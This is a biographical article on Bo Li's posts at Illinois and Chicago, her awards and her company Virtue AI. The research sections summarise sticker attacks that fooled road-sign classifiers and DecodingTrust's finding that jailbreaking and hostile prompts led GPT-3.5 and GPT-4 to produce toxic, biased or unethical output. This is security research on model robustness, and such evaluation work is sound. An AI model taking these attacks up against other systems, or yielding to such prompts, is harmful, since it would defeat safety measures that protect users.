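# Bo Li's career at Illinois, the University of Chicago, Virtue AI and Meta

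## Bo Li's research and her first post at Illinois

Bo Li is a computer scientist who studies the security and trustworthiness of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. She joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2018. The University of Chicago appointed her from July 2023, and Illinois again listed her as an associate professor in 2026. She also co-founded the AI security company Virtue AI and moved to Meta with part of its team in June 2026. That October, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI hires go.

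### Training and appointment

Li received her PhD in computer science from Vanderbilt University in 2016. Most machine learning assumes that the data a system receives in use will resemble the data it learned from. Her thesis, *Secure learning in adversarial environments*, deals with opponents who break that assumption on purpose. An opponent can slip doctored examples into the training data (a poisoning attack) or alter the input once the system is running (an evasion attack), as a spammer does by rewording a message until it gets through the filter. Li treated the contest between attacker and defender as a game and looked for defenses that still work after the attacker has adapted to them.

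An undated talk notice from the University of Maryland lists a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Michigan, which would fit between Li's time at Vanderbilt and at the University of California, Berkeley. Short biographies usually omit it. A UChicago faculty page dates her postdoctoral research at Berkeley with Dawn Song to 2017–2018. Song, a computer scientist, later co-founded Virtue AI with her. Li was at Berkeley by August 2017, when her slides for *Secure Learning in Physical Adversarial Environments* listed the university's security group as her affiliation.

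On September 21, 2017, Robertson (2017) announced in *CS @ ILLINOIS welcomes eight new faculty* that Illinois had hired Li as an assistant professor, starting in the fall of 2018. By April 2019 she was using that title for a guest lecture in Chicago, *Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments* (UChicago CS, 2019), which had the same name as her thesis.

In the United States, assistant professor is normally the first rank on the tenure track. After about six years, the university reviews the person's work and either grants tenure or lets the appointment run out. Tenure is a permanent post that the university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. It usually comes with promotion to associate professor, the rank below full professor. But some universities appoint associate professors without tenure, so the title is good evidence of tenure, not proof. University news offices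 also call people of any rank "professor", as Seidlitz (2023) did with Li in *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI*.

Li is a "Neubauer Associate Professor" in UChicago's *NeurIPS 2023 award winning paper by DSI faculty Bo Li* and a "Research Associate Professor" on the university's undated faculty page. The first is a named professorship, which adds a title attached to an endowment or gift to the ordinary rank as a mark of distinction. A research professor usually works outside the tenure track, often on grant money and with little teaching, so the terms of employment behind the two titles can be very different.

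Bo Li is a common name among researchers, so dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists her as *Bo Li 0026*. She is not the statistician Bo Li, who came to Illinois in 2013, chaired its statistics department from 2019 and left for Washington University in St. Louis in 2024, according to the statistician's page there.

### Robustness, privacy and generalization

Trustworthy machine learning research aims to build systems that resist attacks, protect private data and work reliably on inputs unlike their training data. The Secure Learning Lab, Li's group, divides this work on its page into robustness, privacy and generalization.

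Robustness means that a system keeps giving the right answer while somebody is trying to make it fail. The usual test is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign could lead a program to read it as a speed limit sign. Privacy means that a system does not reveal personal information it has taken in. If a chatbot was trained on a company's old emails, a stranger should not be able to get an employee's address out of it. Generalization means that a system can handle unfamiliar input that nobody has tampered with. A program trained to sort favorable film reviews from hostile ones should be able to classify a review in Shakespearean English, even if there were none in its training data.

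Li's group works on the three together because a gain on one can cost something elsewhere. Researchers had long found, for instance, that making a model harder to attack tended to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Li told Seidlitz that her group's "Learning-Reasoning" framework eases this trade-off by adding human reasoning to what the model learns from data. (A rule that stop signs have eight sides would be knowledge of this kind, and stickers do not change it.)

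Li said in the same interview that no system can be trustworthy against every conceivable attack, so researchers have to specify which attacks they have in mind, called a threat model, and which requirements the system must meet. Any guarantee holds only for those attacks and requirements. Her lab had $1 million to take part in a program on deceptive attacks run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it.

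### The road-sign study

Li's best-documented early work on robustness dates from Berkeley. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) asked whether changes to a real road sign could fool an image classifier from many viewpoints. Li was the fourth of nine authors, three of whom were at Michigan. Most earlier adversarial examples were digital images with changes too faint for a camera to pick up reliably. It was also unclear whether an attack would still work as a car's distance and angle to the sign changed.

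The team built two classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a single label. They trained the first on 17 common American signs, and it labeled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the second on German signs, with American stop signs in place of German ones, and it scored 95.7%. In the laboratory the team photographed altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the road test they fixed a smartphone to a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove toward it at up to 20 miles an hour and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an alteration as successful only if the classifier gave the particular wrong label they had chosen and had labeled the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

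Black and white stickers made the first classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 laboratory positions and in 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. Stickers made the second classifier read the sign as a speed limit of 80 from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames. A printed poster of a subtly altered stop sign fooled the first classifier every time, in the laboratory and from the car. Stickers in the form of graffiti fooled it from only 10 of the 15 positions.

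The researchers got these high rates under favorable conditions. They had full access to the classifiers they attacked, and they cropped each image by hand to closely match the picture of the clean sign. When they cropped more loosely and partly at random, the first classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen 70% of the time, and the second did so 60% of the time. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%. The researchers did not test the sign-reading system of any actual car.

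Researchers in Li's future department quickly objected to the cropping. In October 2017, a month after Illinois announced her hiring, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a car needs a detector, which finds and labels objects in a whole scene, and has little use for a classifier alone. The Illinois group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original team's photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Li and her co-authors had supplied full-resolution videos for these tests. The Illinois group included David Forsyth, whom Li thanked in 2023 as her mentor at Illinois.

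The objection was right about the first experiment but not about detectors in general. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov, Li and others adapted the attack to detectors, and YOLO v2 missed stop signs with stickers in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Posters designed against YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, though moving vehicles remained an open question.

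Commercial cars turned out to be much harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Li and her co-authors, and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. In the other two, they worked in all three runs. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model, and one used the attack Li had worked on.

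Part of the reason seems to be that three of the four models kept a sign in memory once they had detected it. They kept it even when the researchers hid the sign for a full minute, and cleared it only when the car passed the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, so succeeding in 85% of frames may achieve nothing. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for tests on complete, running systems, and a central motivation is that an attack can fool a component without fooling the car. One of the altered stop signs is now in the permanent collection of the Science Museum in London, according to the Secure Learning Lab.

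### DecodingTrust

By 2023 Li's group had turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) assessed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives. Li is listed last of the paper's 19 authors and is one of its lead authors. The team used fixed versions from March 2023 because OpenAI kept updating its models.

For each perspective the team combined several tests into one score out of 100, where higher is better.

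| Perspective | What the team tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Whether the model writes rude or hateful text | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | Whether it agrees with stereotypes about groups of people | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | Whether it still understands sentences after deliberate changes of wording | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | How it copes with unfamiliar styles and with events after its training | 73.6 | 87.6 |
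| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Whether misleading worked examples in the prompt throw it off | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | Whether it reveals personal details from training data or from the conversation | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | Whether it recognizes immoral actions | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | Whether its predictions favor some demographic groups | 77.6 | 63.7 |

GPT-4 trails GPT-3.5 on six of the eight scores, although the paper's main finding was that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard benchmarks. This is because most of the scores mix ordinary tests with hostile ones, and GPT-4 did badly on many of the hostile ones. On a standard ethics benchmark, without worked examples, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 96.1% to 92.7%. But when the team added jailbreaking prompts, instructions written to get a model to drop its rules, GPT-4 misjudged 54.5% of immoral actions, against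 19.9% for GPT-3.5.

The results for stereotypes followed the same pattern. Both models scored 99 out of 100 under neutral instructions, but when instructed to be biased against particular groups, GPT-3.5 fell to 64 and GPT-4 to 40. In the toxicity test, each model continued harmless passages, with 25 attempts at each. GPT-3.5 produced something toxic at least once for 1.2% of passages and GPT-4 for 0.3%. Under hostile instructions, those figures rose to 99% and 100%.

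Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it followed instructions more precisely, including bad ones. This is plausible, but they offer it as a guess because OpenAI had not published the training data. It also fits the cases where GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was better at handling sentences that people had reworded to confuse a model, which contain no bad instruction to follow, and better overall at protecting personal details mentioned earlier in a conversation.

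In the privacy tests, both models could reproduce email addresses from the Enron collection, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence, which very likely means the archive was in their training data. The models also withheld private information when the prompt said it was shared "in confidence" but revealed it when the prompt said "confidentially".

Newer models have long superseded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date. The team had warned that its results might not keep up with model updates, and released its test kit so that others could repeat the work on later systems. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of research on trustworthy language processing, counts DecodingTrust among the first holistic evaluations of proprietary models and groups it with benchmarks that capture a single point in time. The DecodingTrust paper came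 out in June 2023 and listed Illinois as Li's affiliation. When it later won a prize at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, UChicago announced it as the work of its own faculty.

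## The move to the University of Chicago and the return to Illinois

The University of Chicago could present the DecodingTrust prize as its own because it had hired Li in the summer of 2023. In an undated announcement, evidently from earlier that year, its computer science department listed her among nine new faculty members who would arrive over the next two academic years. She was to start in July 2023 as an associate professor, up from assistant professor at Illinois. Seven of the other eight were assistant professors.

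The announcement predates her start, so on its own it shows only that Chicago expected her to join. It is consistent with the evidence from Illinois, where Seidlitz still introduced her as an Illinois professor on June 2, 2023, a month before she was due to start at Chicago. In a second announcement, the University of Chicago's Data Science Institute listed her among six new faculty members for fall 2023 and described her post as a dual appointment with computer science. Neither announcement mentions tenure.

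The move brought Li a promotion that Illinois had not yet given her. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Promotions in Academic Rank and Change in Tenure, 2023-2024* (2023) lists three computer scientists promoted to associate professor with tenure that summer: Christopher Fletcher, Ruta Mehta and Gang Wang. Li is not among the engineering faculty on the list. She had been at Illinois for only five years, about a year short of the usual time for a review, so her absence does not indicate that she failed one.

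### The Neubauer title

Li became the University of Chicago's first Neubauer Associate Professor of Data Science on January 1, 2024, six months after she was due to start there. The university announced her appointment, evidently in early 2024, along with the distinguished service or named professorships of seventeen other faculty members. The post was in both the computer science department and the College, Chicago's undergraduate division. The announcement is the strongest record of her time at Chicago, because it gives an exact date and would be hard to explain if she had never taken up the post.

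The same announcement lists Ce Zhang, a computer scientist who came from ETH Zurich, as the "first" Neubauer Associate Professor of Data Science, from July 1, 2024. Chicago presumably created two posts with the same name, and Li was the first to hold hers.

Li was still at Chicago on November 21, 2024, according to AI Institutes, a directory of people at American AI research institutes. It listed her as an associate professor with a Chicago email address. It also listed her at ACTION, an institute that works on AI for cybersecurity, where her projects included software agents that trace attacks to their source and help systems recover.

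### Back on the Illinois pages

By early 2026, the University of Illinois listed her as an associate professor. On January 20, its *Bo Li* page at the Information Trust Institute, a campus research center, gave that title and named the Siebel School as her unit. On March 19, the *Bo Li* profile in the university's directory of experts listed the same title at the Siebel School, Electrical and Computer Engineering, the Information Trust Institute and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications.

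Li's four titles probably amount to one job, with the Siebel School as her home unit. An Illinois professor typically has one home unit, which holds the tenure and pays the salary, and may have other titles that carry neither. Gang Wang, for instance, became an associate professor in 2023 with tenure in computer science and a second title, without tenure, in electrical and computer engineering. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Appointments to the Faculty, Administrative/Professional Staff, and Intercollegiate Athletic Staff* (2024), approved on May 16 of that year, similarly lists Ning Luo as a full-time assistant professor in electrical and computer engineering, with a second assistant professorship in a research laboratory at zero hours and zero pay.

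### When she returned

No page that names Li gives the date of her return. If the AI Institutes directory was up to date, Illinois began listing her as an associate professor between November 21, 2024 and January 20, 2026. But directories lag, and the last firm date for her at Chicago is January 1, 2024, when her Neubauer title took effect.

Illinois's own web pages were slow to show her new rank. On January 16, 2025, her page in the Siebel School's directory listed no honors after 2022 and still gave her title as "Assistant Professor", eighteen months after she was due at Chicago in the higher rank. A year later, the Information Trust Institute's page showed the new rank above the same honors, office and telephone number. Somebody seems to have corrected only the rank.

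The January 2025 page could also have been right. Universities sometimes let faculty take leave to try a job elsewhere, and if Li had gone to Chicago on leave, she would have kept her Illinois post and the title "Assistant Professor." Her unchanged office is consistent with a leave. So is the Data Science Institute's 2023 announcement, which used the present tense for her place on the advisory board of an Illinois AI center and in the Information Trust Institute. But these details could also have been copied from an old biography, and none of these pages mentions a leave.

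The trustees' papers should show whether Li resigned or went on leave. If she resigned and Illinois later rehired her, she should be on a list of new faculty, with her rank, tenure status, starting date and salary. If she was on leave, the papers should instead record a promotion from assistant to associate professor.

Li is not on the main lists of new Urbana faculty that the trustees approved in March, May and July 2024. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Promotions in Academic Rank and Change in Tenure, 2024-2025* (2024) lists three more computer scientists becoming associate professors with tenure, but not Li. She is also not named in the sabbatical requests in the July papers, but those were for paid research leave, and a job at another university probably would not qualify.

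These gaps make it less likely that Li returned in August 2024, when most of that year's new Illinois appointments began. She could still have returned then, because the trustees also approve hires at other meetings. Together with the AI Institutes entry, the gaps are weak evidence that she returned in 2025.

Two other kinds of Illinois record could settle the matter. The University of Illinois System's *Academic and Administrative Appointments (Gray Book)* lists staff each year with their titles and tenure status. The 2025–26 edition shows each salaried person's share of full-time work for that year and for 2024–25, so somebody who rejoined the payroll in August 2025 should have a figure only for the later year. The university also regularly reports resignations and changed appointments, as in the January 2024 University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Secretary's Report* (2024). A resignation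 by Li in 2023 would rule out a leave.

### The Abbasi title

Illinois has given Li a named title of its own, "Abbasi Associate Professor". On April 30, 2026, the title was on the *Bo Li* page of IQUIST, the university's center for quantum information science, with which she is affiliated. It was also on the AI safety organization FAR.AI's *Bo Li* page on July 24, but FAR.AI probably got it from Li or from Illinois, so this is only modest confirmation.

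Neither page has a starting date. The Illinois pages from January and March 2026 list Li only as "Associate Professor", which could mean either that the named title was new in April or that those directories leave such titles out.

The name of Li's associate professorship almost certainly comes from Sohaib Abbasi, a software executive with two Illinois degrees, and his wife Sara, who together endowed a professorship in computer science. The University of Illinois' *Sohaib and Sara Abbasi Professorship in Computer Science* lists Roy Campbell (2004 to 2019), Tarek Abdelzaher (from 2019) and Jeff Erickson (from 2020) as holders. The link between Li's title and the couple's gift is an inference, because she is not listed and hers is an associate professorship. Abdelzaher and Erickson both appear as current holders, which suggests the gift can support more than one title at a time.

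Seidlitz wrote in *Grainger Engineering Investitures Honor Seven Distinguished CS Faculty* that named appointments are "one of the highest honors the campus can bestow". The university marks them with a ceremony, but the ceremony would not show exactly when Li's title began. Erickson, for example, had held his title since 2020, but his ceremony was for titles of the 2021 and 2022 academic years.

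### The research title at Chicago

On July 27, 2026, when Illinois's pages again listed Li, a UChicago page still listed her as a Research Associate Professor in computer science and the Data Science Institute. The page doesn't define the title. The Illinois trustees place research associate professors outside the tenure system, but Chicago sets its own terms for the position.

The Neubauer post included a place in the undergraduate College. The College does not appear in the research listing, which is consistent with a post that involves little or no teaching. A research title can also be secondary to a main job. In July 2024, for example, the trustees approved a hire at the University of Illinois Chicago (a public university unconnected with UChicago) who would spend three-quarters of her time as a tenured associate professor and one quarter as a research associate professor without tenure.

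Li may have kept a secondary tie of this sort to Chicago when she returned to Illinois. The word "Research" on the page favors that reading, because somebody had to add it. A page left unchanged since 2023 or 2024 should say "Associate Professor" or give the Neubauer title.

The rest of the page looks out of date. Its account of her career ends with her joining Illinois in 2018, omitting both the Neubauer title and her return to Illinois. It describes her research in nearly the same words as Chicago's announcement of the Neubauer title, but doesn't mention large language models, which the announcement lists among her subjects. The text may therefore predate 2024, in which case "Research Associate Professor" could be an early or mistaken description of the post she took up in 2023.

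The title more likely comes from a secondary affiliation, but the page may be out of date, so it doesn't establish that the affiliation still existed in July 2026. Chicago's announcement that Li "will be joining" in July 2023 was still online in October 2026.

### Her present university status

The latest page to place Li at Illinois is Schmidt Sciences' *Bo Li* page, which on August 24, 2026 listed her as an associate professor there and gave Illinois as the institution for a grant on trustworthy AI. The project aims to build a virtual environment in which automated attacks test AI systems and agents, and to determine how much access to a model an evaluator needs for different levels of testing. As the funder, Schmidt Sciences has a practical reason to get the institution right, since grant money usually goes through the university, but the entry may date from the start of the grant.

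Li was an Illinois associate professor in the spring of 2026 and probably still was in August. The Illinois pages date from January to April, before she moved to Meta in June, so they cannot show whether she then took leave from the university, reduced her hours or carried on as before. The FAR.AI and Schmidt Sciences pages are later, but neither organization is her employer. All of these pages predate Meta's announcement in October that it was letting the Virtue AI hires go, so they cannot show whether her position at Illinois changed in the autumn.

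| Post | Start | End | Best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor, Illinois | Fall 2018 | No date; she was due at Chicago in July 2023 | Robertson's 2017 announcement for the start |
| Associate professor, Chicago | July 2023 | No date | University of Chicago, computer science announcement |
| Neubauer Associate Professor of Data Science, Chicago | January 1, 2024 | No date | University of Chicago, announcement of named professorships |
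| Research Associate Professor, Chicago | No date | No date; page online July 27, 2026 | UChicago faculty page |
| Associate professor, Illinois | No date; by January 20, 2026 | No end recorded | University of Illinois, Information Trust Institute page |
| Abbasi Associate Professor, Illinois | No date; by April 30, 2026 | No end recorded | IQUIST page |

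## Her awards and what each was given for

Li won four of her best-known awards as an assistant professor at Illinois, all at least a year before she was due at Chicago. A CAREER grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a project the researcher has proposed, while a Sloan Research Fellowship supports a promising scientist, who can choose what to research. A magazine selects the Innovators Under 35 list. The IJCAI Computers and Thought Award honors a young AI researcher's achievements.

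### Innovators Under 35

The magazine MIT Technology Review named Li to its 2020 list of 35 innovators under 35. Illinois CS reported her selection on June 17 (*35 Innovators Under 35 for 2020*, 2020). Winners mainly received publicity. Park (2020), writing about another winner, reported that the magazine would present all 35 in its July/August issue and at an online conference in October.

MIT Technology Review chose Li for "devising new ways to fool AI" to make it safer. Its main example was the altered stop sign, which it credited to Li and her colleagues. It also mentioned subtle changes to an object's shape or texture that hide it from image recognition, and a method that uses one neural network to find weaknesses in another so that Li can repair them. The magazine called her one of the first to show that such attacks work on physical objects. That description is fair if her co-authors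 on the road-sign study share the credit.

The magazine also reported that IBM used her techniques to protect its Watson AI, that Amazon used them to protect Alexa, and that a handful of autonomous-vehicle companies had adopted them. It did not identify the techniques or quote anyone at the companies, which weakens the report as evidence of her influence. Amazon gave her research awards in 2019 and 2020 and had made her a visiting academic by February 2022. Her Illinois profile also lists a 2019 IBM award, but companies can fund research without using it in their products.

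MIT Technology Review also runs regional lists. A committee picked the 2020 China list from more than 600 candidates, according to the magazine's *Judges 2020*. Li comes from China but was on the global list, so that figure doesn't measure the competition she faced.

### The CAREER grant

The NSF, a US government agency that funds basic research, gives CAREER grants to tenure-track faculty in their first five years. The grants are usually about $500,000 over five years, according to *Two CAII Faculty Affiliates awarded NSF CAREER Awards*, a notice from Illinois's Center for Artificial Intelligence Innovation. Northwestern University's *Five young researchers receive NSF CAREER awards* (2026) calls the grant the agency's most prestigious honor for junior faculty, but the NSF makes about 500 a year across all fields, according to UM-Dearborn's *Cybersecurity researcher Birhanu Eshete scores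 prestigious NSF CAREER Award*.

Li's NSF CAREER Award dates from 2021. That June, Seidlitz (2021) reported in *NSF CAREER Award Positions Bo Li to Provide a More Secure Framework* that the grant was worth $500,000 over five years and started on June 3. The University of Illinois also dated the award to 2021 when it announced her Sloan Fellowship the following year. But her University of Illinois profile gives 2020, and the Secure Learning Lab's news list puts the award under October 2020. She may have heard that autumn that the NSF meant to fund her, since applicants often learn of a decision months before the money starts. The October 2020 date could also be a mistake, since the lab's list has the wrong month for at least one other award.

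The project started from Li's observation, which she shared with Seidlitz, that humans are less vulnerable than machine learning models to adversarial attacks. This led her to think that models could become more robust by using information they normally ignore. That information could be "intrinsic", concerning the properties of the model and its data, or "extrinsic", meaning knowledge about the world, such as the rules that govern road signs.

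The project had three aims:

- Write efficient algorithms that extract intrinsic information from models and datasets automatically and use it to make a given model more robust.
- Build a complete machine learning pipeline that includes human knowledge and inference, and that can also explain its predictions.
- Demonstrate better security, with guarantees, in real applications such as autonomous driving.

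A guarantee here is a certificate, a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer. For an image classifier, the limit might be a small change in the brightness of each pixel. The proof covers every change within that limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but a sticker that hides part of the sign could easily exceed the limit.

Under the second aim, one network might judge what a sign means while others report its shape and the letters on it, and a reasoning stage would check whether the answers fit together. An attacker would have to fool several networks at once, because "speed limit" conflicts with "eight sides". An Illinois thesis, *Improve and certify ML robustness by integrating exogenous information*, develops a "sensing-reasoning pipeline" of this kind and an algorithm that certifies the whole pipeline. The title and approach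 are so close to Li's proposal that the thesis probably came out of the same line of work.

Li planned to spend the money on two more PhD students and on computing. The award shows that the NSF's reviewers thought the plan was good and that Li could carry it out. They judged this before the work began, so the award is not evidence about the results.

The five-year NSF grant ran until about June 2026, covering both her move to Chicago and her return. Any record of the NSF transferring it between universities could help date both moves.

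### The Sloan Fellowship

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, named Bo Li a Sloan Research Fellow on February 15, 2022 (Illinois News Bureau, *Bo Li named 2022 Sloan Research Fellow*, 2022). She was one of 118 fellows in seven fields (Sloan Foundation, *Announcing the 2022 Sloan Research Fellows*, 2022) and one of 20 in computer science, according to Boston University's *Congratulations to Assistant Professor Mark Bun for winning a 2022 Sloan Research* (2022).

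Each fellow received a single payment of $75,000 for two years. Fellows could spend it on staff, travel, equipment or summer salary, and the university could not take a share for overhead. That freedom is much of the award's appeal, because the sum is small compared with a CAREER grant.

The Sloan Foundation's *Sloan Research Fellowships* gives the rules as of May 2021, shortly before Li's round. A department head or another senior researcher had to nominate each candidate, and a department could nominate no more than three. The nomination included two of the candidate's papers, a one-page research statement and three letters of support. The foundation warned that letters from co-authors and mentors were less useful than letters from people less close to the candidate. A committee of senior scientists in each field then chose the fellows for their independent research, creativity and potential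 to lead. The fellowship was for Li's record as a whole, and the announcements do not single out any one result.

Candidates also had to be on the tenure track, but without tenure, on September 15 of the year of nomination. For a 2022 fellow that date was September 15, 2021, so the fellowship is good evidence that Li was on the tenure track at Illinois but not yet tenured then. She moved to Chicago during the two-year fellowship, which began in September 2022. The Sloan Foundation requires fellows to report a change of institution, so it should also have a record of when she left Illinois.

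### The Computers and Thought Award

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's oldest conferences, gives the Computers and Thought Award to "outstanding young scientists in artificial intelligence". Royalties from *Computers and Thought*, a book edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, originally funded the award, which IJCAI now funds from its own income. IJCAI's description of the award doesn't mention an age limit or a sum of money.

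Anybody in the AI community could nominate a candidate in 2022, according to IJCAI (2022). The nominator wrote up to 2,000 words on why the person deserved the award, and up to three supporters could add 1,000 words each. Maria Gini, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, chaired the awards committee. Li was the only winner that year. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2022 award winners* (2022) reported on June 6 that IJCAI had announced its awards, and Li gave her prize lecture on July 29.

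IJCAI cited her work on the connections among robustness, privacy and generalization. It also credited her with showing how models are vulnerable to attack and "how to eliminate these vulnerabilities" with mathematical guarantees. The quoted phrase is an overstatement if it means every vulnerability, since Li herself has been cautious about what such guarantees cover.

Of Li's awards, the IJCAI award is the strongest endorsement of her finished research. The NSF assessed a plan and Sloan partly rewarded promise, but IJCAI asked specialists to compare what young researchers had already done. It usually picks one or two people at a time, and Li was the 33rd winner since 1971. Earlier winners include Andrew Ng, Daphne Koller and Stuart Russell, whom Li has named as an influence from her time at Berkeley. *CS Faculty Earn 2022 Distinctions Awarded by Research Associations, the University System*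 (Seidlitz, 2022) quotes her describing them as "names that I have respected for so long".

### AI's 10 to Watch

*IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the engineering association IEEE, has named ten rising researchers every two or three years since 2006. For the 2022 list, a committee drawn from different regions and branches of AI chose from dozens of nominees, according to IEEE Computer Society's *2022 Recipients of AI's 10 to Watch Announced*. The magazine had extended eligibility for that round to researchers up to ten years past their PhD, and Li was about six years past hers.

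The magazine cited two lines of work. The first adds domain knowledge and logical reasoning to models that learn from data, to provide guarantees of their robustness. This work is close to the CAREER project and overlaps with IJCAI's citation, so the award is more another panel's approval than recognition of a new achievement. The second is a way to publish large, complex datasets while protecting the privacy of the people in them. The magazine also said that industry had deployed her work, but did not say where.

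The Secure Learning Lab dates this award to June 2022, which is probably a year too early. Pang (2022) was still inviting nominations in *Call for Nominations* on May 17, 2022, and the magazine described the winners' work in its March/April 2023 issue. On June 2, 2023, Seidlitz wrote that Li had just learned from Twitter why colleagues were congratulating her. So the "2022" list was announced in about May 2023. By then, Chicago had probably already decided to hire her.

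### The prizes for DecodingTrust

The other two major prizes went to the whole DecodingTrust team, not to Li for her career. She has a strong claim to a share of the credit because Wang and colleagues mark her as one of seven lead authors.

DecodingTrust won an Outstanding Paper Award in the NeurIPS 2023 Datasets and Benchmarks track, a separate part of the conference for papers that provide data or tests for other researchers to use. The track gave two such awards that year, one to DecodingTrust for a benchmark and one to a collection of climate simulations for a dataset (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). The track accepted 322 papers, and the main track accepted 3,218 (NeurIPS, 2023 fact sheet). Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, who also worked on DecodingTrust, won an Outstanding Paper Award in the main track for different work.

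A year later, DecodingTrust won the US National Security Agency's (NSA) 12th annual competition for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, which covered papers published in 2023 (Rigby, *12th Annual Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition*). The public nominated 42 papers, and the agency's research director selected the winner with NSA specialists and outside experts (NSA, 2024). Under the current rules, authors cannot nominate their own papers (NSA, *About the Competition*).

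The agency valued the paper mainly as a framework that others could use to test later models. Adam Tagert, who runs the technical side of its Science of Security program, said that a generative AI company had already built a leaderboard on it. Although he did not name the company, his account is better evidence of influence than most of her awards because it describes somebody using the work.

The NSA's announcement of December 10, 2024, also lists Li at Illinois, less than three weeks after the AI Institutes directory listed her at Chicago. She could have already returned, but the agency may well have copied her old affiliation from the paper.

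### Conflicting dates and other honors

| Award | Secure Learning Lab's news list | Illinois profile | Best-supported date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators Under 35 | June 2020 | 2020 | June 2020 |
| NSF CAREER | October 2020 | 2020 | Grant began June 3, 2021 |
| Sloan Fellowship | February 2022 | Not listed | February 15, 2022 |
| Computers and Thought | June 2022 | 2022 | By June 6, 2022 |
| AI's 10 to Watch | June 2022 | 2022 | 2022 list, announced about May 2023 |
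| NeurIPS paper award | August 2023 | Not listed | December 11, 2023 |
| NSA paper prize | Not listed | Not listed | December 10, 2024 |

The lab's list gives the wrong date for the NeurIPS award, since NeurIPS (2023) announced the awards on December 11. Other differences are harmless. For example, Amazon calls one of its grants a 2020 award, while the lab lists it under April 2021, presumably when the news came out.

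The Illinois profile also includes teaching awards, prizes from within the university, a best paper award and first place in a 2022 competition for software that verifies neural networks. The lab reports the competition result as a group achievement. Unlike these honors, some of the company awards pay for a particular project. Amazon's 2020 award, for instance, was for a service to evaluate the robustness, fairness and privacy of machine learning systems, which is close to the business Li later co-founded.

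## Virtue AI, the move to Meta and the departure

In 2024 Li founded Virtue AI, a San Francisco company that tests and protects other companies' AI systems, with three other academics, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin. The year appears on the *Virtue AI* page of Lightspeed, one of the company's main investors, and in a company release reprinted by the trade site SecuritySenses. Li was chief executive. Lightspeed lists Song as a board director, Koyejo as chief responsible AI officer and Guestrin as chief scientist.

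### Funding

On April 15, 2025, Virtue AI announced that it had raised $30 million in a seed round and a Series A, usually a startup's first two sales of shares to professional investors. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures led the funding. Prosperity7 also invested, as did the existing investors Factory, Osage University Partners, Lip-Bu Tan, Amarjit Gill and Chris Re. Tan, who had also founded Walden Catalyst, had just become chief executive of Intel.

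The same release described the founders as experts from Stanford, Berkeley and Illinois, and did not mention Chicago. "Illinois" presumably referred to Li, which is another small hint that she had returned there by April 2025, although Koyejo had also taught there.

SecurityWeek's *Virtue AI Attracts $30M Investment to Address Critical AI Deployment Risks* gives the same total and lead investors. The dates of the two rounds are less clear. Lightspeed says it made a seed investment in 2025, but a 2026 company announcement, *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*, puts the Series A in 2024. A Series A normally comes after the seed round, so one of these labels is probably imprecise.

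The company had 20 staff at the time, and Li planned to have about 50 by the end of 2025, according to Axios's *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). She said in the funding release that companies kept running into poor evaluation methods, inefficient guardrails and manual checks that held up launches. As an example of a preventable failure, Axios cited the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about the airline's discount for bereaved travelers, an error that cost the airline money.

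### How the products work

Virtue AI's products cover four stages in the life of an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. A bank's agent, for example, might read customers' emails, look up their accounts and draft replies.

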